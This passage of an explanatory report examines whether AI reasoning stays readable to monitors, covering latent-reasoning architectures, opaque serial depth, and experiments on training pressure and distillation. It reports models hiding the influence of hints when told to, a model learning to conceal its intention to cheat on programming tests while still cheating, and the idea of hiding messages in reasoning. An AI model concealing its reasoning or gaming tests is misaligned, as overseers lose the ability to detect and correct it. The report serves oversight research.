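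Depth also stays the same if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to remain legible, but thought this would encourage companies to train models to produce clean-looking reasoning, which might be less honest. Depth doesn't change either when developers train a model to do in one pass several steps it used to write out. Depth limits how many steps a model can do silently, but a model can learn to use those steps better. Researchers therefore also need to test what models can do without a chain of thought, as they have with GPT-6 Astra.

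A shallow model may also learn abilities from a deep one. Developers often train models on text written by other models, a method called distillation. A deep model might work out how to hide messages in its reasoning, and a shallow model trained on its output could learn to do the same, even if it couldn't have worked out the method itself.

Depth alone can understate how much unreadable computing a group of agents can do. If ordinary transformers send each other internal numbers instead of text, information can pass through one model after another without becoming readable, which increases depth. But if 1,000 agents already reason internally for as long as they run, connecting them this way may hardly increase depth, because each agent's own chain of reasoning is already as long as the task. The group could still do about 1,000 times as much unreadable computing as one agent. Sheffield and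 colleagues suggest tracking the total amount of computing that connected models can do without passing through text, as well as depth.

### Why a figure available before training is useful

Direct tests of monitorability come closer to what overseers care about, but they need a trained model. By then the developer has paid for the training run, and if the results are bad, it must either release a model that is hard to oversee or write off much of the cost. A developer can calculate depth before training, at almost no cost. The calculation also leaves less room for dispute than a test, where researchers can disagree about whether the task was too easy or whether the model performed as well as it could.

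Small trials of a new architecture can be badly misleading about how well it will perform at full size, as MiniMax found with hybrid attention. But developers can calculate the full-size design's depth without training even a small version. They may therefore know how much silent reasoning a latent design would allow before they know whether it is worth building, which is when it is easiest to give up.

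Depth is also a better basis for a limit than the type of architecture. A ban on looped transformers would exclude a model that runs 60 layers twice, even though it is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. And a limit on the number of loops would allow the design that shares attention data between loops, although its depth keeps growing as the text gets longer.

However, outsiders can't calculate the depth of a secret architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the company hasn't published the details needed to check this. Redwood Research wants companies to give independent experts access to such evidence.

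## Experiments with models that reason outside text

Opaque serial depth shows how much silent reasoning a design allows, but developers will give up readable text only if silent reasoning makes their models better or cheaper. This gain is *G* in the earlier arithmetic. Most public attempts to measure it use models with a few billion weights or fewer.

### Two early designs

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in December 2024. A Coconut model reasons by feeding the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of writing a token, and it returns to text for the answer. The researchers began with a model that wrote out its steps, then replaced more of those steps with these vectors at each stage of training.

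The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got about 34% right with Coconut, 43% with written reasoning and 17% with neither. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic puzzle that involves searching a network of made-up categories (97% against 78%). The researchers suggested that a latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one.

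In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers read the text in, four layers repeat, and two more produce the next token. With 32 repeats, the calculation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model outputs a token. The number of repeats varied at random during training, so users can choose how long the model computes before each token.

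Huginn gained much less from extra loops than from writing out its reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* describes a GSM8K test in which the model had to answer without a chain of thought. Raising the number of loops from 4 to 32 lifted its score from 3.11% to 4.93%, and further loops didn't help. With written reasoning, it scored 24.87% on one measure and 38.13% on another. However, Huginn is a base model, and nobody had trained it to use its loops to work through problems.

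### Reasoning in invented words

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) kept the ordinary transformer but had it reason in a vocabulary of 64 invented tokens, such as "TOKEN_F". The model can use at most 128 tokens of this reasoning, which they call an abstract chain of thought, before it answers. It still writes its reasoning down, but people can't read it. By Redwood Research's definition, invented tokens don't count as readable points, so opaque serial depth rises even though the architecture is the same.

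The invented tokens mean nothing at first, so the researchers used written reasoning to give them a meaning:

1. They showed the model a question, a written chain of thought, a string of invented tokens and the answer, but blocked the answer from attending to the written chain. The written reasoning could then help only by way of the invented tokens.
2. They had the model produce invented tokens from the question alone, and trained it on those tokens followed by the correct answer.
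3. After three rounds of this, they used reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the answers.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights. MATH-500 has competition maths problems, HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 has problems from a hard American maths exam. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens, including those in the answer.

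| Test | Trained on answers alone | Written reasoning | Invented tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.8 (394) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| HotpotQA | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.4 (499) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 (2,745) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than two points. A company that pays for every token its models generate would find that very attractive. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by almost eight points, so the tokens aren't just giving the model extra time to compute.

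However, there are several reasons to doubt that a frontier developer would save as much. The model could use at most 128 invented tokens, so at least 3,310 of its 3,438 tokens on AIME were in the ordinary answer. It was evidently still doing much of its work in text on the hardest problems. Ramji and colleagues also left Qwen's built-in thinking mode off, so their baseline was much weaker at long reasoning than Qwen can be. And they didn't compare invented tokens with a model trained to write short, readable reasoning. The closest comparison was a method that gradually removes written steps until the model does without them. It scored 88.6 on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, about two points lower than the invented tokens.

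### Why recurrence is expensive to train

Coconut gives up the parallel training that helped transformers displace LSTMs, a drawback that invented tokens don't have. In an ordinary transformer, each layer's calculation for token 500 uses information about token 499 only from lower layers, which the chip has already computed for every token. If token 500 instead needs the last layer's numbers from token 499, the chip has to finish token 499 first. For a 24-layer model reading 8,192 tokens, the longest chain of work grows from 24 layers to 8,192 × 24, or about 197,000, and most of the chip sits idle while it waits.

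Xi Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way to avoid most of this cost. Their model writes ordinary tokens, but it also feeds back the last layer's numbers. If *h* is that list of numbers for the previous token and *e* is the list that represents the token just chosen, the next input is

*u* = (*A h*) · σ(*B e*),

where *A* and *B* are learned matrices and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. The chosen token therefore controls how much of each internal number gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computing needed per token.

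To train the model, the researchers approximate the feedback with repeated passes over the same text. The first pass is an ordinary one. For the second, they shift every token's final numbers one place to the right, combine them with the next token, and run the network again on all positions at once. A third pass does the same with the second pass's numbers. They used a single pass for 75% of training, two passes for 22% and three for 3%, so the average cost was

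0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times that of ordinary pretraining. The 3% turned out to be essential. Without it, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. With it, the model stayed stable for 1,000 passes.

### How much the wider channel gained

The models in this experiment had a billion weights and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The best version used three passes for a quarter of its training, so it took 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary model trained on the same text. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens. Xi Wang and colleagues didn't train one, but they trained ordinary models on 400 billion and a trillion tokens. The table includes an estimate of the score in between, which assumes that each doubling of the text adds the same amount. All the scores are percentages after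 instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. HumanEval and MBPP test how well a model writes short programs.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 600 billion (estimate) | Ordinary, 1 trillion | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 46.8 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
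| HumanEval | 44.9 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |

With equal compute, the feedback seems to add between one and four points. The scores with feedback also rely on the model reading each question twice. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of under two points there means little.

The full-bandwidth model beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests with 60% of the computing, a saving of about 1.7 times. The most favourable result came from multiple-choice tests, where a version trained on 100 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 400 billion, a saving in computing of about 2.7 times. If the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, as Sheffield and colleagues assume, a developer that passed up the 1.7-fold saving would fall about four months behind, and one that passed up the 2.7-fold saving would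 fall about seven months behind. Such a delay would be a noticeable safety tax, but both savings are far smaller than the transformer's estimated 77-fold advantage over the LSTM in 2017.

The switch took little effort, which is the more worrying result for inspectable designs. Training can start from an ordinary checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and add the feedback near the end. The feedback also works with existing software for running models after small changes. Nearly all the investment in ordinary transformers therefore carries over, so it does little to discourage a switch to this design. The researchers haven't yet converted anyone else's pretrained model, so it is unknown how much effort that would take.

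Going back may be just as easy. With the feedback switched off, the same weights scored within about a point of an ordinary model trained on the same text. But the researchers also trained the model in its ordinary mode throughout, and a developer that stopped doing so might not be able to go back.

Other groups are trying to pass even more information from one token to the next. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design in which parts of the network can read the outputs of individual deeper parts from the previous token, as well as the final result.

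### What more reinforcement learning would change

The need for parallel training has helped keep models' reasoning in readable text, but it matters less as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. During reinforcement learning, a model already has to write one token at a time. It finishes the last layer for one token before starting the next, so feeding that layer's output back into the model takes almost no extra compute.

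Suppose that feedback adds 28% to the cost of pretraining and nothing to the cost of reinforcement learning. The whole project then costs about 28% more if pretraining is 99% of the developer's training budget, 14% more if it is half, and less than 6% more if it is a fifth. Reinforcement learning also rewards final answers, so the model doesn't need examples of latent thoughts to copy. No such examples exist, whereas the internet is full of written reasoning.

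The assumption that feedback adds nothing is too generous, though. After the model generates an answer, the training software has to calculate how likely the current version of the model was to write it. With an ordinary transformer, the software can do this for all tokens at once. With latent feedback, the probability of each token depends on internal numbers that the software can recover exactly only by going through the answer in order. Xi Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the numbers stored when the model wrote the answer, or approximating them with a few passes. The approximation was close after three passes, but they haven't tried either method in reinforcement learning.

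Reinforcement learning may also stop growing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that increasing reinforcement learning about 10,000 times brings the same gain as using 100 times as much computing when the model is run. He argues that such increases were possible only because developers started with so little of it, and that they will soon be impractical. If he is right, pretraining will keep a large share of the budget, and parallel training will stay valuable. But he also expects most further gains to come from much longer reasoning, which would make shorter latent reasoning more attractive.

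### Fixed loops and open-ended latent thought

A transformer that loops a fixed number of times is closer to an ordinary transformer with more layers than to a latent reasoning model, though people often treat looping and latent reasoning as the same thing. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens and runs the same 22 layers twice. It computes through 44 layers and then has to write a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that a looped model might be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because reusing weights limits what the layers can do.

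Coconut has no such limit, so its silent reasoning can be as long as its developers allow. The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to classify because it writes a token after every pass. Xi Wang and colleagues say that it adds no depth during generation, and the total number of layers is indeed the same, since either kind of 24-layer model goes through 24,000 layers to write 1,000 tokens. But in an ordinary transformer, a readable token interrupts the silent computation every 24 layers. The full-bandwidth model passes unreadable numbers alongside every token, so its silent computation can continue through all 24,000 layers. The researchers acknowledge that this makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder.

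Their model doesn't seem to use much of that freedom. They took four of its answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct its stored internal numbers from the text alone. Three passes, only 72 layers in total, reproduced the numbers with an error of about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same 99.88% of the time. If the model had been carrying long silent calculations from token to token, a reconstruction this shallow should have failed. The training method may explain this, since it works only if the numbers settle after a few passes. Reinforcement learning on hard problems could still teach a model to use longer chains of silent calculation.

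A fixed number of loops is also easier to change than the number of layers. Doubling an ordinary transformer's layers requires new weights, but a developer can sometimes increase a looped model's depth by changing one setting. Developers currently have little reason to do this, because Huginn stopped improving at around 32 loops, and a study of another looped model found that doubling its loops raised its average success rate by less than one percentage point.

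### Can overseers still follow these models?

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Han Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) was prompted partly by speculation that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. The researchers tested two models from ByteDance's Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, because Ouro was the only open family that could both reason well and run with different numbers of loops. Ouro normally uses four loops, and they also tried six and eight. The larger model has 48 layers, so its calculations were 192 to 384 layers deep.

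The experiment used 865 questions in eight tasks, mostly from the MonitorBench benchmark. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's guess that happened to be the right answer. Another model read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the hint had led to the answer. In the two hardest versions, the prompt included an instruction to hide the hint's influence.

A model will sometimes get the answer right without the hint, so the score allows for that. If a model is right 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint explains at least 60/80, or 75%, of its right answers with the hint. If the monitor notices the hint's influence in 60% of those right answers, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 80%.

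More loops made the hint harder to detect in three of the eight tasks. When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-weight model to conceal the hint, its scores changed as follows:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. The chains of thought didn't get systematically shorter, and changes in accuracy didn't explain the drop either. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops wrote that it needed to find a way to the answer without relying on the user's guess. With eight loops, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

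This is evidence that depth can make concealment easier, but it is limited. The logic task had only 50 questions, and the models were running outside their normal setting when they used six or eight loops. The models were also given the right answer, so they didn't need to write out long reasoning to reach it. The test therefore measures how readily a model reveals what influenced it, not whether more loops let a model complete a difficult plan without writing it down.

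Han Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six models that don't loop. When the models were told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8% and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Looping twice evidently doesn't make a model unusually hard to monitor, though these models differed in training data and much else. But a September 2026 forum post by Nick Kuhn and colleagues reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they tested.

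DiffusionGemma, the Google model that drafts 256 tokens at once, gives the most encouraging result for a model with a latent channel. Engels and colleagues compared it with the Gemma 4 model it is based on. In some tests, they changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the response how the change had affected the model. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could identify which one the model had used. The two models were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder.

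One reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes long responses in blocks, finishing 256 tokens before starting on the next 256, so its longer reasoning still passes through text. The researchers also couldn't test what matters most for safety, whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one available test of it.

The model can reason within a single draft in ways that the finished text doesn't show. The researchers asked it to continue a number sequence but to replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it. In another case, it answered a question about square numbers with 9, worked through the reasoning that came after the answer, and then changed the 9 to an 8. Overseers can still find these steps if they save the intermediate drafts.

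### Arguments for and against a switch

Most of the information that a token leaves out seems to be of little use to these models in the next step. This weakens the common argument that developers will abandon text because tokens carry so little. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while the full-bandwidth model's internal list of 1,536 numbers holds about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each, nearly 1,500 times as much. Passing on that much more information gained the model only a few points, and DiffusionGemma lost no accuracy on benchmarks when researchers cut its internal numbers down to a handful of likely tokens.

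A latent channel helps a model only if the model learns to use it during training. This weakens another argument, that latent reasoning must eventually win because a model with a latent channel can do everything a text-only model can, and more. The full-bandwidth transformer fits this description, since it can run with its feedback on or off. But when Ramji and colleagues skipped the stage that gave their invented tokens meaning and went straight to reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0 on MATH-500, slightly below the 82.4 it had started with.

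This failure supports a common counterargument, that it is hard to move models away from natural language because they learn to reason from human text. One result from the full-bandwidth experiment also supports it. The base model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, but much of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, written by ordinary models, taught it to spell everything out again. A developer could avoid this by training the model on its own reasoning.

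The full-bandwidth transformer adds only two matrices to a transformer and keeps almost everything else, so it is strong evidence against another argument from sceptics of latent reasoning. They infer from the long record of unstable recurrent networks that a successful design would have to be very different from a transformer, and would start without years of accumulated improvements.

It also weakens the argument that commercial demand will protect readable reasoning. Engineers use chains of thought to find faults, and customers use them to improve their prompts. If a developer switched to something like Coconut, both groups would lose these uses at once and would complain. A full-bandwidth model would still produce text that probably looked normal, so customers might not notice if the text explained less of what the model was doing.

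### What small models can show about large ones

Small experiments are good at showing that something is possible. After the full-bandwidth results, developers can no longer assume that recurrence across tokens is too expensive to pretrain. But small experiments don't reliably predict how large the gain would be in a frontier model. It could grow with scale, as the transformer's did, or disappoint, as MiniMax's hybrid attention did.

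Xi Wang and colleagues think that larger models will benefit more from feedback, because their last layers contain richer information. But a larger model can already do more in a single pass, so it may need feedback less. Settling this would take training runs at several sizes, and the researchers say they lack the resources to find out which kind of feedback works best at large scale.

The results on monitoring are even harder to extend, because none of these experiments gave a latent channel as much reinforcement learning as frontier models receive. Training on that scale would most encourage a model to develop long calculations outside text. Engels and colleagues list heavy training on outcomes among the changes that could make a future model's latent space much more opaque. They also trace part of DiffusionGemma's transparency to a design choice that pushes its internal numbers towards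 those that represent real tokens, and another developer might not make that choice.

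## Experiments on training and the readability of reasoning

Training can make a chain of thought less useful for inspection, even in an ordinary transformer. Researchers have studied this by keeping the architecture fixed and varying what they reward. Their results suggest that rewarding correct answers leaves most reasoning informative, though sometimes strange, while rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it misleading.

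### How a reward changes the words

Pretraining gives a model its natural-language prior, and reinforcement learning starts from there. In the simplest version, the software scores a whole response and then moves the weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) · Σ ∇ log π(*w*ₜ).

Here *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward for similar attempts, and π(*w*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The symbol ∇ is the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. The sum includes the tokens in both the chain of thought and the answer. If a response scores above average, every word in it becomes more likely, including words that contributed nothing, so a model can pick up odd verbal habits.

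A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such neutral incentives less harmful than ones that directly discourage ordinary language.

Rewards for short reasoning do discourage readable reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. Cutting the reasoning from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 reduces the penalty by 0.2 points, which raises the expected reward unless the chance of a correct answer falls by at least 20 percentage points. The model may learn to do some steps without writing them out, or to pack several ideas into one word. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers who studied the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributed a decline in transparency partly to training methods and efforts to save computing. They had also found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match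 a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the extra computing it needs is a safety tax.

Rewarding reasoning that a grader approves of creates a different problem, because a model penalised for a bad thought can raise its score either by behaving better or by leaving the thought out.

### Penalising bad thoughts

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. In the ordinary version of the training, the reward depended only on the results. In the other, a second model also read the chain of thought and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat.

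Baker and colleagues found that a little training against the chain of thought made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model learned to hide its intention to cheat and still cheated at a significant rate. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would have thought the cheating had nearly stopped. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to train hard against the chain of thought, even if that means giving up some performance.

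*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's reasoning could become less informative even when graders saw only the final output. It identified two causes. One is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this indirect pressure. The other is that each token depends on earlier ones, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that score well, training will reinforce that reasoning too.

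They also found that developers can reduce both effects by using separate weights for reasoning and answers, or by applying the grader's penalty only to the answer. With the second change, the penalty in the formula above affects only the terms for the answer's tokens. Both changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so developers may be able to avoid some of the damage without giving up much.

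However, neither experiment shows how much pressure a frontier developer can safely apply. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers didn't know what kinds and amounts of pressure a chain of thought could withstand. They also thought some training on the reasoning itself might be worthwhile if it greatly improved alignment and made monitoring only slightly harder. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that Google DeepMind has developed a framework for working out when developers can optimise reasoning without risking its readability.

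### When reasoning becomes hard to read

Besides hiding a model's intentions, a chain of thought can be unintelligible. DeepSeek trained an early version of its reasoning model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on correct answers and no prior examples of good reasoning. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were often hard to follow. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples, then rewarded it for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which is a rare direct measurement of how much performance is lost by making reasoning more readable.

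Jose (2025) compared 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of the reasoning models, though not Anthropic's Claude, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave clear answers. Harder questions made this worse. In one test, accuracy fell by about half when a model could use only the readable parts of its reasoning, so the unreadable parts evidently weren't all filler. But when models answered the same question repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more accurate. This suggests that a developer might be able to make the reasoning readable without losing much accuracy.

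It is also unclear how much of the strangeness comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 became known for phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Versions of o3 from before its safety training had much less of this repetition, although many people blamed it on training for correct answers. OpenAI's safety training applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, directly to the chain of thought. The safety training therefore seems to have made o3's reasoning harder to read. The earlier versions still used some words in unusual senses, however, so safety training doesn't explain all of the strangeness.

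In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about strange chains of thought, one participant argues that Anthropic's training has clearly put pressure on Claude's reasoning to look like ordinary, helpful prose. If so, Claude shows that developers can keep reasoning readable during reinforcement learning, but not that it stays readable by default, or that readable reasoning is as informative as it looks. Another participant notes that the published examples of strange reasoning are cherry-picked.

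Measurements made during training are more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces a study of how reinforcement learning, pretraining and longer reasoning affect monitorability. The researchers followed two frontier training runs and found no material decline on average. But the chain of thought became shorter and monitorability fell on some tasks where the model could answer with less reasoning, and so had more choice about what to write. These included science questions with a hint that gave away the answer.

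Reinforcement learning may make reasoning harder to fake. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" while they worked. Among more than 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check cut this ability by more than a factor of ten. A later OpenAI test, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, casts doubt on this benefit because GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time.

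### What later models inherit

Developers train new models on the output of old ones, so a mistake in training one model can carry over to the next instead of being corrected there. This is the most direct way for an early training choice to affect later systems.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual method. An existing model, the teacher, writes a chain of thought and an answer for each of many questions. The developer discards the responses with wrong answers and trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the rest. *HEAL* (2026) divides the student's error into two parts:

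error = −Σ log π(*p*ₜ) − Σ log π(*a*ₖ),

where the first sum covers the tokens of the teacher's reasoning and the second covers those of its answer. If the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 100, about 95% of the terms reward the student for copying the reasoning. A correct answer reached through gibberish passes the filter, and the student then learns the gibberish.

According to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba and Google used a different method for Qwen3 and Gemma, in which the student model wrote its own text and the developers then moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. This method can also pass on the teacher's choice of words.

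*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studied thought anchors, the sentences in a chain of thought that most influence what follows, using a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different model family. After the student had trained on the teacher's reasoning, the two models' attention patterns matched more closely on which sentences mattered, on average over 128 chains of thought. This was a small first test, but it suggests that the student picked up part of the teacher's way of reasoning as well as correct answers.

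Distillation passes on other traits unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They were also less likely to leak private information. Developers therefore can't assume that a student model will be as readable as its teacher just because it keeps another good quality.

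Few experiments address readability itself. None of these studies trained one student on clear reasoning and another on garbled reasoning, with equally accurate answers, and then checked whether the difference lasted through further reinforcement learning. That experiment would be the most useful for the argument about path dependence, and even a small laboratory could run it. The method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) might help. For each sentence a distilled model writes, it compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student assign to it, which indicates where the sentence probably came from.

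Developers can also filter for readability. DeepSeek did this when it prepared R1's reasoning for further training, removing chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs and blocks of code. A simple model shows how much filtering could matter. Suppose each generation of a company's models inherits the previous generation's share of unreadable reasoning, except for a fraction *f* that filters remove, and new training adds *d* percentage points. The share *x* then changes from one generation to the next according to

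*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *f*) *x*ₙ + *d*,

and settles at *d*/*f*. If *d* is 2 points, it settles at 20% when filters remove a tenth of the inherited problem, and at 4% when they remove half. A company that improved its filter from a tenth to a half would see the share fall from 20% to 12% after one generation and 8% after two. Under these assumptions, inheritance slows recovery but doesn't prevent it.

Filters may work less well than this in practice. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained. They report that pretraining and this fine-tuning together seemed to cause most of the model's safety-relevant traits, but caution that other model families may differ. They also tried simple filters to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data, but these failed. A result in *Subliminal Learning*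 (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) may explain why. A student model trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model picked up the teacher's preference for owls, though the lists never mentioned owls. This happened only when the two models started from the same or very similar weights, as successive models from one company might.

A model could also inherit problems from one with a different architecture. For example, a shallow model could learn from a deep one to hide messages. Sheffield and colleagues' proposed measure wouldn't reveal this, because it depends on the student's own architecture and allows training on other models' garbled reasoning. They therefore ask developers to disclose any distillation from models with high opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* considers ways to distil a model that reasons opaquely, and finds drawbacks both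 in copying its reasoning and in copying only its outputs.

Web text is a slower route. Pretraining data now include many pages written by AI, but these mostly contain finished answers, and some companies show users only summaries of their models' reasoning. Much of the data is still human writing, which pulls models back towards ordinary English.

### What developers say they do

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines tell developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't rule out supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, which seems to have made o3's reasoning harder to read.

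Even the narrower rule is hard to follow. OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for graders that could see the chain of thought, and found some in the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

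OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the much larger training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one of these experiments used more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

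Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern was about rare but important statements. For example, a model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and be marked down by the grader each time. With 1.5% of attempts affected, this would happen in 15 of every million attempts. (The review gives 150 in a million, apparently by mistake.) The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal, while a general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3%.

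Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one can exceed a whole academic experiment. Redwood supposed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and seeing the reasoning changed its judgement 1% of the time, that would still affect

10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

Redwood also thought that training on earlier models' outputs and the spillover that Drori and colleagues studied could plausibly matter more than the accident. Both problems could occur even if a company kept every grader from seeing the reasoning.

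Developers have started to check for such damage. Shah and Farquhar say that Google DeepMind built an automated rater for the readability of reasoning, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Most of these claims still rest on the companies' word. That may change. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research will have a team inside OpenAI for four months and publish a report on training incentives.

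### Whether training choices are easier to reverse

A training choice is usually easier to undo than an architectural one. A developer can change a reward in an afternoon, return to a copy of the model saved before the damage, and repeat only the later training. Korbak and colleagues suggest using an earlier copy in this way if monitorability declines. A new architecture usually requires new pretraining, although the full-bandwidth transformer shows that some architectural changes can be added late and may be easy to switch off.

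This advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's training budget. Repeating all of it costs a tenth as much as starting again if it takes up a tenth of the budget, but half as much if it takes up half, and the release is delayed as well. OpenAI's choice to retrain the Instant model but not the Thinking one fits this pattern.

A harmful training choice is also harder to notice than a risky architecture. Measuring opaque serial depth can reveal a risky architecture in advance, but the only sign of training damage may be that the model leaves out a sentence it would otherwise have written. By the time someone suspects the damage, the company may have trained several other models on the affected model's output. Redwood Research is moderately concerned that this will make such faults hard to fix.

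Some training choices are also too profitable to reverse. In a forum discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, researchers recalled that some people in AI safety had earlier opposed rewarding models only for outcomes and wanted humans to judge the process instead. That position never had as much support as chain-of-thought monitoring has now, and after o1 nearly every leading developer adopted outcome rewards. Developers could still remove a length penalty or hide reasoning from a grader without giving up the gains from outcome rewards.

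Even these cheaper reversals require models and data that predate the mistake. A company could store copies of each model from before reinforcement learning, record which model wrote each piece of training data, and keep a large set of reasoning from sources it trusts. Storage costs very little compared with a frontier training run, but a company can't create an untouched copy afterwards.

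## The cost of modular and interpretable-by-design models

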